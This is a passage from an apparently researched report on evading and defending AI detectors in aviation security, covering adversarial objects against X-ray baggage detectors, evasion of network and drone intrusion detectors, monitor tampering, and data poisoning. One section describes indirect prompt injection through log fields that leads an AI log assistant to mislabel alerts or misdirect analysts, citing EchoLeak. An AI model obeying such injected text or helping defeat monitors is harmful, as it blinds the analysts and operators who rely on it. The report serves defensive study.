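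The evidence for aviation is limited, and not only because there were few episodes. An airliner's autopilot does not normally contain a learned critic whose estimates a monitor could watch. The attack followed one fixed schedule, and the attacker did not try to keep the critic's estimates steady. The method also relies on detecting a break between two patterns, but its running average adjusts to new values. A much slower drift might shift that average gradually and leave no clear break.

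*Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), another simulation with drones, does include an attacker who knows the detector. The detector relies on the fact that a nearby transmitter looks different from different places in the swarm, while a satellite thousands of kilometres away looks almost the same to every drone. The researchers let the attacker adjust the transmitters to make this difference as small as possible. Against 16 drones, the best arrangement they found reduced the difference by at most 1.8%. Against four drones, the reduction was between 8% and 42%. These figures come from a local search, so a better attack may exist.

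Moving the false position slowly helped the attacker little, because the trace depends on the transmitter's distance, not on how far the false position has moved. The probability of detection within one minute was between 0.96 and 1.00, but the simulations covered only one rate of drift. These figures do not apply directly to a single airliner, because its receivers are not spread out like those of a swarm.

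## Evading AI baggage screening

Travellers trying to evade APIDS, the software that searches baggage scans for prohibited items, control only what they pack. They are in a much weaker position than the researchers in the experiments on recorded flight data, who could change any value.

### From a scan to an alarm

The scanner sends X-rays through the bag and measures how much radiation reaches the other side. For a ray that crosses several objects, the intensity at the sensor is

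I = I₀ · exp(−(μ₁x₁ + μ₂x₂ + …))

where I₀ is the intensity before the bag, x is the thickness of each object and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which depends on density and atomic composition. Each pixel therefore records the combined effect of everything along one line through the bag. Modern scanners take one image at low energy and one at high energy. According to *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* (2021), the pair makes it possible to estimate the effective atomic number, a rough guide to the material. The colours on a screener's display represent materials in this sense and have nothing to do with the colours of the objects.

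A neural network then searches the image for patterns it has learned. It outputs boxes around suspected items, each with a label such as "knife" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Some networks, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then classify them, while others, such as SSD, do both in one pass. The software discards duplicate boxes and raises an alarm if any remaining score passes the threshold.

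Researchers usually score these detectors by mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the true box, usually by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Average precision summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds for one type of item, and mAP is the mean over all types. mAP is not a detection rate, since a detector that labels a folding knife as a utility knife scores lower even though a screener would open the bag either way.

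### Why attacks on photographs do not carry over

Researchers have fooled object detectors that work on ordinary photographs by altering pixels slightly or by attaching printed patterns to real objects, such as stop signs. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) explain in *X-Adv* that neither method suits a baggage scanner, because the traveller cannot edit the image and surface colours and textures barely show up in X-rays.

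Anything an attacker adds to a bag can only darken the image, because every object contributes a positive amount to the sum in the formula above, although a digital attack can lighten some pixels and darken others. *Seeing Through the Data*, by Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues, describes X-ray images as semi-transparent, with objects blended from front to back. A prohibited item therefore still affects the pixels it shares with other objects, whereas in a photograph an object in front would hide it.

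The attack must also work when the bag's contents shift and at whatever angle the bag enters the scanner. Many scanners take a second image from another direction, and an object that misleads the detector in one view may not mislead it in the other. Jia, Ma and Chen (2025) report in *Delving into End-to-End Dual-View Prohibited Item Detection for Security Inspection System* that dual-view machines now outnumber single-view ones.

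### What the X-Adv experiments found

Liu and colleagues presented X-Adv at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2023 and described it as the first study of physical attacks on X-ray detectors of prohibited items. The attacker places specially designed but otherwise harmless objects in the bag with the prohibited item, without covering it.

The researchers tried both white-box and black-box attacks. In the black-box tests, the attacker knew only what the detector was for, so they developed the attack on a substitute model and relied on it transferring to the detector. The researchers attacked four detectors: SSD, Faster R-CNN, DOAM and LIM. Some members of the team had helped design the last two for X-ray images. In the digital tests, they inserted simulated objects into images from two public datasets. OPIXray contains five kinds of blade, and HiXray contains items such as batteries,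 liquids and lighters.

The table gives mAP on OPIXray. The "untuned objects" column is a control in which the researchers added similar objects without optimising them against any detector.

| Detector | No attack | Untuned objects | White-box attack | Attacks transferred from the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 72.2% | 61.5% | 19.2% | 26.9–45.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 64.9% | 53.1% | 23.3% | 28.4–30.0% |
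| DOAM | 74.0% | 67.8% | 23.1% | 38.6–55.1% |
| LIM | 73.1% | 66.4% | 22.5% | 39.3–53.7% |

The control matters because any extra clutter makes detection harder. Detection performance fell by 6 to 12 percentage points with clutter alone and by 42 to 53 with the optimised objects, so most of the drop came from the attack. On HiXray, mAP fell from 63–67% to 33–39%. Laptops, which fill much of an image, were almost unaffected.

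These figures don't show how many items would get through, because any wrong label counted as a success for the main attack. The researchers also tried a version that aims to make the detector treat the item as background, which is what a smuggler would want. Against DOAM on OPIXray, this version reduced mAP less, to 38.8%, but caused more misses: 1,632 against 1,274 for the main attack. Isaac-Medina and colleagues count 1,781 items in the dataset's test set. If Liu and colleagues used all of it, the detector missed about 92% of items under the background version and 72% under the main attack. But both counts treat an item as missed unless the detector finds it with a confidence of at least 0.8. Some items would probably have fallen short of that without any attack, and an airport with a lower threshold would miss fewer.

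For the physical test, the team designed objects against one DOAM model, packed real versions among everyday items, and scanned them on a commercial machine of a type common at stations and airports. They then ran the 80 resulting images through three detectors they had trained separately on images from the same type of machine.

| Detector | No attack | Contents arranged as intended | After small shifts | Random arrangement |
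|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAM | 91.4% | 33.2% | 51.0% | 76.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 95.4% | 24.7% | 57.4% | 75.6% |
| LIM | 96.2% | 29.5% | 51.4% | 77.3% |

The effect persisted in real scans, but it depended heavily on the contents staying where the attacker wanted them. With a random arrangement, the loss was only 15 to 20 points. Ordinary clutter may have caused some of that loss, since the physical test had no untuned objects for comparison.

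The introduction to X-Adv overstates the experiment when it describes a successful attack on a commercial X-ray inspection system. Only the scanner was commercial. The team used academic detectors because the scanner's maker keeps its detection software secret. Stronger detectors were also available. Without an attack, the four in X-Adv reached 65% to 74% mAP on OPIXray, while the six more recent ones that Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested reached 85% to 92%. Nobody seems to have tested whether the newer designs resist this attack better.

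### What the defences recovered

Liu and colleagues tried three defences. The simplest, adding random patches to the training images, raised DOAM's mAP under attack on OPIXray from 23.1% to 46.7%, with almost no loss on ordinary bags. Adversarial training worked better when the training examples came from X-Adv. An SSD-based detector trained this way reached 53.5% under attack and 73.5% without an attack. Training on a standard pixel-level attack gave little protection. In the physical test, random patches raised mAP from 33.2% to 51.2%, and training on X-Adv examples gave 59.2%.

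Even the best defence left a detector performing well below its normal level. The objects in the test differed from those in the training data, but the same method produced both. The poor result of pixel-level training suggests that protection against one kind of attack may not extend to another.

The third defence was a separate classifier meant to recognise bags containing attack objects. The researchers trained it on a different attack and concluded that it failed to generalise, because its accuracy against X-Adv was only 57% to 77%. But they also report an area under the curve of 97% to 99%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The classifier therefore ranked the images very well, and its accuracy was probably low because the threshold was in the wrong place. Moving the threshold might make this defence work, although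 an airport would need examples of the new attack to know where to put it.

### Whether CT changes the result

CT scanners measure the bag from many angles and reconstruct a three-dimensional volume. Objects that overlap in a flat X-ray image occupy separate places in the volume, which removes some of the confusion attackers can exploit. An attack would also have to still work after the reconstruction. Results from flat images therefore probably transfer poorly to CT, but this is an inference from how the scanners work, not a measured result.

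CT has its own weaknesses. Mouton and Breckon's *A Review of Automated Image Understanding within 3D Baggage Computed Tomography* lists poor resolution and clutter among the obstacles to automated detection. The review predates current scanners, so its description of resolution may be out of date.

*An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) comes closest to a test with an unknown adversary. The researchers developed their method on 188 baggage scans from a medical CT machine, containing 446 objects of three materials, and then tested it on separate scans that included new materials. This shows how the software handles unfamiliar materials, but nobody chose those materials in response to its output.

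No published study seems to have tested deliberate evasion of a CT baggage detector, or of any certified airport system. *CRaFT-XDet* (2026), which proposes a new X-ray detector, still cites X-Adv as its evidence on deliberate physical attacks. Much of the other recent work on robustness is about detectors that lose accuracy without being attacked.

### Losing accuracy without an attacker

A detector may perform worse after an airport changes its scanner or when travellers pack differently. *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2022) calls differences that arise mainly from the imaging process and hardware "endogenous shift". A person may not notice these differences in the images.

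Some detectors work well on images from a scanner they were not trained on. In *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues trained models at Durham University on cabin baggage images from a Smiths Detection scanner and tested them on metro baggage images from a Nuctech scanner, then did the reverse. On the metro images, a Faster R-CNN model trained on cabin images scored 0.85 mAP, against 0.86 for one trained on metro images. On the cabin images, the model trained on metro images did slightly better than the one trained on cabin images. Two other designs lost about three to six points. The comparison covers only firearms and knives.

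In the same study, the team also tested its models on images of 200 real weapons and 200 harmless look-alikes from a third make of scanner. The best model trained on the cabin-baggage data had found 99.9% of the weapons on its own scanner, with no false alarms. On the third scanner, it found 81% and wrongly flagged 11.5% of the look-alikes. The look-alikes explain the false alarms but not the missed weapons, which were probably due to the new scanner or the new bags. Gaus and colleagues call the look-alikes "adversarial", but they do not test evasion, which involves making a real weapon look harmless.

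Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025), in *ALDI-ray*, found that detectors performed poorly when trained on one of the three parts of Tao and colleagues' benchmark and tested on the others, averaging 40.2% mAP without adjustment. After the detectors had also learned from unlabelled images from the new source, the average rose to 56.4%, and a newer type of network did better still. The average score for knives rose from 16.5% to 41.4%, but one category fell from 85.2% to 77.1%, so an airport that adapts a detector should check each type of item separately. The study has no scores for detectors trained and tested on the same part, so it does not show how much the change of scanner lowered performance.

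These remedies do not address evasion. Training on images from a new scanner helps a detector learn what ordinary bags look like on that machine, but an attacker looks for an unusual bag that still gets a low threat score. If an airport's detection rate drops in routine tests, it should suspect the scanner, the software or the mix of bags before suspecting an attack.

### The datasets behind the scores

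Privacy rules and limited access to scanners keep public X-ray datasets small, according to *BGM* (2024). They also cover prohibited items unevenly. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) reports that only 0.85% of the more than one million images in the SIXray dataset contain a prohibited item. HiXray, the dataset Liu and colleagues used, has no firearms or knives. *STING-BEE* (2025) says that simple category labels do not reflect how cluttered real bags are.

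Isaac-Medina and colleagues, also at Durham, examined how such features affect six detectors on three datasets. The missed items tended to be smaller than the dataset average. One dataset, PIDray, has separate test sets for images with a single item, several items, and deliberately hidden items. Every detector scored 14 to 27 points lower on hidden items than on single ones, while the number of items made little difference. The hidden set is therefore a better guide to performance against a smuggler than the overall average, although whoever hid the items did not adapt to any of these detectors.

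Even these labels can mislead. For guns, all six detectors scored higher on the hidden set than on the supposedly easy one, with one rising from 0.10 to 0.65. Concealment is very unlikely to have raised the scores, so the guns or the images in the two sets must differ in some other way. ECAC has its own method for testing APIDS, but Isaac-Medina and colleagues point out that research in the field relies heavily on a few public datasets. A high score on one of them may reflect the images as much as the detector.

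### Obstacles for an attacker, and the risk of a shared model

Someone repeating X-Adv at an airport would lack most of what the researchers had. The researchers could use a scanner freely and inspect the internals of their substitute model, and their attack used more than 200 rounds of feedback for each batch of images. A traveller gets very little feedback and takes a risk with each attempt. If each attempt had a hypothetical 30% chance of ending in a search, the chance of completing ten without one would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

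Other software also checks the bag. In the trade article *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, Juergen Kappler of Smiths Detection describes two families of algorithms in the company's products. Deep learning recognises the shapes of prohibited items, while more conventional software analyses density and effective atomic number to find explosives. An attack that fools the deep learning model may not fool the conventional software, but that software is little help in finding a knife.

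Human screeners cover a wider range of threats, and Liu and colleagues name them as the reason a real attacker would still struggle to get a prohibited item through. The researchers reported their results to two suppliers of X-ray inspection services and an airport user, and advised the airport to keep using human inspectors. That protection is weaker in alarm-only screening, where human screeners see a bag's image only if the AI flags it, so an attack that evades the AI also keeps the image from them.

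If many airports use the same model, an attack that may not be worth developing for one checkpoint could be worth developing because it works at fifty. A leaked copy of the software would also expose all of those airports at once. The X-Adv results suggest that using different models would reduce the damage from an attack but not prevent it. For each of the four detectors, an attack built against another model still lowered mAP, but left it 5 to 32 points higher than an attack built against the detector itself.

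It is hard for outsiders to tell how much airports' detection models vary. The scanner's brand is a poor guide, because one company's detector can run on another's machine, as Bielby (2024) reports in *SeeTrue's AI threat-detection technology integrated with Smiths Detection checkpoint baggage scanner*. Durham University's *next generation airport scanners* claims that the university's research has improved scanner software at eight companies. Models with a common starting point may share weaknesses, although shared research does not mean that the eight companies sell the same model. All four detectors in X-Adv used the same underlying image network, VGG-16, which may partly explain why attacks transferred between them. An airport that buys from two suppliers to avoid a shared weakness would need to ask each whose model it uses and what that model was built on.

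## Evading or disabling intrusion detection on aviation networks

A network intruder has more freedom than a traveller packing a bag, because the intruder can rewrite software and test it in private. An altered attack must meet different conditions to keep working on office computers, aircraft wiring and drones.

| Setting | What detectors observe | What an attacker can change | What the attack still needs |
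|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and airport IT | Network traffic, files, program behaviour, logs | Timing, padding, encryption, choice of tools | Access to the target and the harmful action itself |
| Aircraft data bus | Order and timing of messages, voltage on the wire | Values inside a correctly timed message | A device on the bus that other devices will accept |
| Drone | Flight data and radio traffic | Small shifts in reported values | Enough error to divert the drone |

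### Airline and airport computers

Network detectors usually reduce each connection to a few measurements, such as its duration, the amount of data sent in each direction and the gaps between packets. An intruder can send stolen data more slowly, pad it or encrypt it and still complete the theft. Other detectors are programs called agents, which run on each computer to inspect files and monitor other programs. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses the administrator's own tools leaves little for an agent to detect, because the intrusion involves no malicious software.

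Malicious files also leave room for evasion because a program file can contain text or data that never runs. An attacker can add or alter this content to change how the file looks to a detector without changing what it does. In the best-known case, from July 2019, the Australian firm Skylight Cyber studied a copy of a commercial antivirus product from Cylance that relied on machine learning. The researchers found that material from a popular game made the model much more likely to rate a file as safe. When they added some of this material to a sample of 384 malicious files, the product rated close to 90% of them as safe. Cylance then issued a fix.

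Attackers can now automate part of this work. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, Kyle Avery of the security firm Outflank presented a small language model that he had trained to write programs that evade Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint. About 8% of its attempts raised no alert. This low success rate matters less to an attacker with a private copy of the defence, who can test programs against it and discard the failures. If attempts were independent, 30 of them would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.92³⁰) of producing at least one success.

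These cases involve general-purpose products that airlines and airports buy just as other businesses do, so the evasion results apply to aviation more directly than most others. However, a file that gets past one agent may still be detected by its later behavior.

### AI assistants that read logs

Some security teams use assistants built on large language models to summarise logs and rank alerts. Logs record user names, file names, web requests and email subjects, all of which an attacker may be able to choose. In an attack known as indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts an instruction in one of these fields, and the assistant may follow it instead of treating it as data.

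The attacker might want the monitor to rank an alert as harmless, or to include a false explanation in its summary that misdirects the analyst. Unlike the attacks on malware detectors, this requires no change to the malicious program. The attacker can also inject text through a system they have not yet entered, because failed logins are logged too.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, shows that prompt injection affects commercial products. Instructions in an incoming email could make the assistant send out internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers. Copilot is an office assistant, but AI security monitors also read text from strangers alongside confidential information.

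Filters meant to detect injected instructions offer limited protection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting the attacks to each defence. Most of the defences failed against more than 90% of the attacks, although their developers had reported low failure rates. There seems to be no published study of a similar test on an AI assistant in an airline's or airport's security centre.

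An injection can do more damage when the assistant has more authority. If the assistant can close alerts by itself, an injection can keep the analyst from seeing them. An assistant that only adds a summary beside the original alert is less risky, because the analyst can still notice that the summary contradicts the alert.

### Message timing on aircraft buses

An aircraft's instruments and computers exchange messages over shared wiring called a data bus. According to *ARINC 429 Cyber-vulnerabilities and Voltage Data in a Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulator*, research on bus security has concentrated on MIL-STD-1553, a 1973 military standard used in aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35. Civil airliners mostly use ARINC 429 and its faster successor, AFDX. None of these older buses checks who sent a message.

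MIL-STD-1553 is unusually predictable. A bus controller tells up to 31 other terminals when to send and receive, following a schedule that the aircraft's designers have fixed in advance. Stan, Elovici and colleagues (2017), in *Protecting Military Avionics Platforms from Attacks on MIL-STD-1553 Communication Bus*, used this regularity to detect messages that arrive out of order or at the wrong time. Their detector learns which message normally follows which. For two consecutive messages of types a and b, the score is

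score = P(a) × P(b | a)

where P(a) is the share of training messages that are of type a, and P(b | a) is how often b comes next. The type of a regular message includes its usual interval, so a correctly addressed message at the wrong moment also gets a low score. The threshold is the lowest score of any pair in the training data. Here a low score raises the alarm, and a pair that never occurred in training always does so.

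The team built a test network with real bus hardware and ran three attacks on it, two that sent false messages and one that flooded the bus. After about four seconds of training in each case, the detector flagged all 3,432 malicious messages and none of the roughly 18,900 normal ones. The team also ran the detector on two attack-free recordings from a real system. False alarms fell to zero after three seconds of training on one recording and to nearly zero after five seconds on the other.

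These recordings lasted only 68 and 83 seconds. If false alarms occurred at random every 22 seconds on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the remaining 65 seconds of the first recording. A short recording also leaves out rare but legitimate events, such as a switch to a backup instrument. Because the detector treats every unfamiliar sequence as an attack, it might raise a false alarm while the crew is dealing with a fault.

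Stan and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method would probably miss an attacker who puts false data in a message with the right address, order and timing, because it does not examine the data. They propose adding one detector that checks the sender's electrical signal and another that checks whether the data values make sense.

### Electrical fingerprints and AnoMili

Two transmitters of the same model produce slightly different voltages because their components are never identical. A detector can learn these differences and use them to check whether a message came from the right device. Imitating another device's voltage is harder than imitating its timing, because software has little control over the electronics.

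Levy, Maman and colleagues (2022), in *AnoMili*, combined voltage and timing in one system for MIL-STD-1553. It works in several steps:

- When the aircraft starts, an autoencoder compares the voltages on the bus with those it learned earlier. Any extra device changes the electrical load, so this check can reveal one that only listens.
- During operation, a separate classifier for each known device estimates whether a message's voltage matches its claimed sender.
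- An LSTM autoencoder examines four messages at a time and looks for unusual order, timing or length.
- When one of these checks raises an alarm, another program identifies the likely sender and describes the event in words for the pilot.

The researchers tested the system on two networks of real bus hardware, each with six devices. The start-up check distinguished perfectly between 3,000 signals from the normal network and two sets of 3,000 recorded with an extra device attached, whether that device was sending or silent. The voltage classifiers were more than 99.45% accurate. The LSTM autoencoder flagged every malicious message in six attack scenarios with no false alarms. When the researchers moved it from one network to the other without retraining, it still flagged every malicious message, and at least 98% of its alarms were correct. But both networks followed the same specification,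 so this result is only weak evidence of how well a detector would transfer between aircraft types.

Even a detector with high accuracy per message can raise too many false alarms on a bus. The real system that Stan and colleagues recorded carried about 440 to 570 messages a second. At 500 a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce one false alarm every two seconds. This matters for AnoMili because its voltage check raises an alert for each message that fails.

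Levy and colleagues assume an attacker who can listen to the bus, learn its normal patterns and imitate them, but their experiments use only fixed attacks that don't adjust to the detectors. The most serious gap is in detecting attacks from a genuine device that an attacker has taken over. In one scenario, a compromised navigation system sent a false location, and the detector flagged the message mainly because of its unusual length. If the device had instead changed the position inside its regular message, the sender, voltage, length and timing would all have been normal, and none of AnoMili's checks examines the position itself.

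AnoMili also includes an alternative to the voltage classifiers that involves no learning. A small addition to each device's bus hardware blocks any outgoing message whose sender address is not on a list of addresses the device may use. In the tests, it stopped every impersonation attempt. This method produces no score that an attacker could lower, but the aircraft's operator would have to modify every device, and a compromised device could still send false data under its own address.

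### Fingerprinting an airliner's bus

Each ARINC 429 line has one transmitter and up to 20 receivers, and a receiver's wiring does not allow it to transmit. An attacker who takes over a receiver's software therefore cannot use it to impersonate the transmitter. *Hardware Fingerprinting for the ARINC 429 Avionic Bus* (Wool and Gilboa Markevich, 2020) considers an attacker with brief physical access, such as a technician, who replaces a genuine device with a malicious one. The new device may behave normally for a long time before it does harm, and until then a detector that reads only the messages would find nothing wrong.

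The detector samples the voltage of each 32-bit message, known as a word, and cuts the signal into 127 short segments so that it can compare the signal's shape regardless of the data. It classifies each segment as normal or not by its distance from similar segments in the training data. If a word has too few normal segments, the detector treats the whole word as anomalous.

The median error rate for a swapped transmitter was 0.12% per word when the threshold was set so that misses and false alarms were equally common. On a fully loaded line, this would still cause about three false alarms a second. The researchers therefore added a "suspicion counter". It works much like the cumulative-sum test for slow GPS drift, but adds 1 for each anomalous word and subtracts 1 for each normal one.

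With the alarm level at 20, the tests produced no false alarms. The detector found a swapped transmitter in less than 50 milliseconds and a swapped receiver in less than 3 seconds, even in the slowest cases. Wool and Gilboa Markevich conclude that an airline could detect such a swap during pre-flight checks. The detector could not reliably find an added receiver, which would let an attacker listen without replacing anything.

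The absence of false alarms is less certain than it would be with 18,000 independent tests, because the researchers reused 18 recordings with different starting points. Each recording contained about 3.2 seconds of test data, so the tests covered roughly a minute of separate signal. The researchers also calculated that a suitable counter level would reduce the risk of a false alarm during a ten-hour flight almost to zero, even if the detector misjudged 40% of normal words.

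That calculation assumes that errors in successive words are independent. If a temperature change alters every word in the same way, the errors will be correlated. Once the detector misjudges more than half of the normal words, the counter tends to rise and will eventually reach any level. The study did not test the effects of temperature, supply voltage or ageing, all of which matter in an aircraft. AnoMili adapts to gradual changes by retraining its voltage classifiers after every message they accept, which gives an attacker a way to influence what they learn.

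The transmitters were not airliner instruments. The researchers assumed that the attacker would use ordinary commercial hardware, and they did not try to build a device that imitates the original's voltage. Research on cars gives some reason for caution. Levy and colleagues cite studies in which attackers imitated the timing of genuine car components, and a 2021 attack in which a specially designed device defeated voltage-based detectors.

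Routine maintenance creates another difficulty, because replacing a faulty instrument changes the electrical fingerprint and someone has to retrain the detector. Wool and Gilboa Markevich restrict retraining to authorised staff so that an attacker cannot make the detector accept a malicious device. But their assumed attacker is a technician, who may be one of those staff. Someone other than the person who installed the part would therefore have to approve the retraining.

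### Black-box attacks on drone detectors

Researchers have tested drone detectors against attackers more directly than detectors for aircraft buses. In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues at Florida State University and Tennessee Tech University studied five detectors. Each used 31 physical measurements, such as position and speed, and 34 features of the drone's Wi-Fi traffic. The training data came from normal flights of a small DJI Tello drone and from flights in which false data diverted it from its path.

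In these black-box attacks, the attacker had no access to the training data either. For the transfer attacks, the researchers built a substitute model from a public dataset of 35 normal and 40 malicious flights by the same type of drone. For the query attacks, they repeatedly changed records based on the detector's outputs. The table gives the share of malicious records that each detector flagged.

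| Detector | No evasion | Transfer, gradient-based | Transfer, optimised for small changes | Query, labels only | Query, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Support vector machine | 95.9% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Feedforward network | 99.4% | 76.7% | 80.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
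| LSTM | 99.6% | 68.6% | 34.8% | 39.3% | 32.0% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of several decision trees, failed almost completely. Aboelmagd and colleagues conclude that query attacks consistently do more damage than transfer attacks, but their figures support this only for query attacks that use the detector's scores. Query attacks that see only its labels did less damage to the feedforward and convolutional networks than the gradient-based transfer attack did. Hiding a detector's scores from outsiders may therefore help, though it did not protect the random forest.

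It is unclear whether the altered records still represent attacks. The study's formulas apply the changes to benign records, and the study does not report whether a drone would still leave its path after the changes. The features include hardware addresses and frame types, which an attacker cannot change by a fraction without making the message invalid. The false-alarm rates also changed, for example from 9.9% to 39.5% for the convolutional network under one attack, which should not happen if the normal records in the test stayed the same. The study shows that the models are fragile, but it provides only weak evidence that someone could divert a drone in flight without setting off an alarm.

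### What the drone defences recovered

In *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*, Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues proposed a defence, an autoencoder that passes each record through a transformer and then an LSTM. They trained it only on normal flights and compared it with four detectors trained on labelled attacks.

| Detector | Accuracy without evasion | Accuracy under three evasion attacks |
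|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 86.0% | 64.9–65.2% (two attacks only) |
| Feedforward network | 91.4% | 70.8–72.7% |
| LSTM | 98.4% | 76.3–86.0% |
| Transformer | 98.9% | 76.3–87.0% |
| Combined model | 94.5% | 90.3–93.3% |

The combined model lost far less accuracy under attack, but it was about four points less accurate than the LSTM or the transformer when there was no evasion. An operator who rarely faces a capable attacker would still have that lower accuracy every day. The study reports no false-alarm rate, so it does not show whether the lower accuracy would mean more missed attacks or more unnecessary alarms.

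It is also unclear whether the researchers calculated the evasion attacks against the combined model itself. A model trained only on normal flights may flag altered records because the alterations look abnormal, as happened with the ADS-B detectors that Luo and colleagues attacked. A fairer test would let the attacker look for changes that make a malicious record easier for the model to reconstruct.

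*Adversarial Data-Augmented Resilient Intrusion Detection System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, by Asif, Rahman and colleagues at Florida International University, studied white-box attacks on another autoencoder, one that detects GPS spoofing and jamming. The detector's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 73.5% under a one-step attack and to 77.1% under an attack that made larger changes in repeated steps.

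The researchers then retrained it in two stages. They first added artificial flight data similar to the records that the detector found hardest to judge, and then added attack examples. Averaged over attacks of different strengths, detection rose as follows:

| Training data | One-step attack | Repeated-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 26% | 63% |
| With artificial data | 68% | 99% |
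| With artificial data and attack examples | 94% | 99% |

The recovery is large, but the same two methods produced both the training examples and the test attacks. The attack that takes many small steps also did less damage than a single step of the same total size, when it should normally do at least as much. This suggests that the many-step attack was poorly tuned, in which case the 99% overstates the detector's resistance.

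These figures mostly don't apply to airliners. Richeson and colleagues flew their drone over a 10-by-10-foot mat, collected ten files of normal data and ten of malicious data, and showed a diversion of about one foot. An attacker could intercept the drone's commands because they travelled over Wi-Fi, whereas an airliner's crew and autopilot control the aircraft through internal systems. An airliner also has several navigation sources and a crew who can compare them. The need to test detectors against attackers who adapt does apply to airliners, since detectors that flagged more than 99% of ordinary attacks missed more than half once the attacker adapted.

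### Tampering with the monitor

An intruder who gains control of the monitor no longer needs to evade its detector and can disable it instead, most simply by stopping the agent. Ransomware groups have used programs built to do this, some of which exploit flaws in genuine, digitally signed drivers to gain the privileges they need. Regular "heartbeat" messages from the agent can reveal that it has stopped, but they help only if someone investigates when the messages cease.

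Altering the model or its rules attracts less attention because the monitor still appears to work. An intruder with administrator rights could exclude one folder from scanning, mark one device as trusted or raise a threshold. The suspicion counter for ARINC 429, for example, was tested on a bus that carried 610 words a second, or about 22 million in ten hours. If someone set the alarm level above 22 million, the detector would examine every word of a ten-hour flight and never raise an alarm, even if every word was anomalous.

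The intruder can also cut off or falsify the detector's data without altering its software. A detector that receives no data cannot detect an attack, and some monitoring screens do not distinguish between an absence of alerts and an absence of threats. In the experiment by Richeson and colleagues, the attacker sat between the drone and its controller and replaced the drone's reported status before the controller recorded it, so the logs contained the attacker's version of the flight. A monitor that relied only on those logs would have had no accurate record to compare them with.

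Finally, an attacker may keep an alarm from reaching anyone. AnoMili's blocking hardware reports attempted impersonation over the same bus it protects, so an attacker who floods the bus could delay or destroy the report. On the ground, an intruder might filter the emails that carry alerts or close the alerts in the analysts' queue. These attacks work equally well against a simple rule and an advanced model, so better training does not prevent them. They mainly require access, which insiders and suppliers may already have.

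### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Security agents need high privileges to watch other programs and to resist attempts to stop them, so a failure in the agent can crash the whole computer. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US security company, accidentally crashed Windows computers by sending a faulty update to its Falcon agent.

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. The update was a file of detection settings rather than a new version of the program. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, the settings required 21 input values but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted area and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking software had approved the file because of a separate flaw. Earlier tests had not revealed the mismatch because they accepted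 any content in the last field.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already crashed often crashed again when they restarted. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Microsoft estimated that the fault affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. These included computers that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on.

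Airlines worldwide cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Delta Air Lines recovered more slowly than its competitors, partly because its crew-scheduling system could not keep up with the changes. Its aircraft could still fly, but the airline could not reliably match them with crews. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at roughly $500 million.

The incident also indicates what an attacker could achieve by taking over a security supplier's update system. A digital signature would not have stopped the faulty file, because a signature only proves that an update came from the supplier, and this one did. The fault was so damaging because the file reached millions of computers before anyone could see its effect on the first few.

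CrowdStrike has since corrected the checking software and added a test to the agent that prevents it from reading beyond the available values. It now releases such files in stages and lets customers choose how soon to receive them. An airline can delay updates on the computers it needs most, but this also delays their protection against new attacks.

In 2025, Microsoft began giving security companies early access to a version of Windows that lets their agents run outside the kernel. A crash in such an agent should stop only the agent, not the computer. The change also removes some of the agent's own protection, so Windows must prevent an intruder with kernel access from switching it off.

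## Poisoning the data from which detectors learn

An attacker may be able to poison a detector just by sending it data, without the software access needed to tamper with a monitor. If the operator later trains the detector on that data, the detector can learn to treat a planned attack as normal. The most direct evidence comes from web servers and industrial plants, where detectors learn from a steady stream of measurements, much as a detector of false aircraft positions would.

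### Who can reach the training data

A detector passes through five stages between the first recording and the latest update. At each stage, different people can insert false data or let it through.

| Stage | What happens | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Receivers, scanners and network sensors record data | Anyone who can transmit a signal, pack a bag or run a volunteer receiver |
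| Labelling | People or software mark each record as normal or as an attack | Annotators, their contractors, and anyone who can fool the labelling software |
| Training | Engineers combine the data with code and often with a model trained elsewhere | Staff, suppliers of data or models, and intruders in the developer's systems |
| Release | The developer tests the new model and distributes it | Anyone who can alter the tests or approve a failed result |
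| Retraining | Data from daily operations goes back into the model | The same people as at collection, again and again |

Most outsiders can add records but cannot change or delete existing ones. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) call this "append" permission, as opposed to "write" permission. An insider with write permission can do far more damage with far fewer records, for example by relabelling every example of one type of attack as normal.

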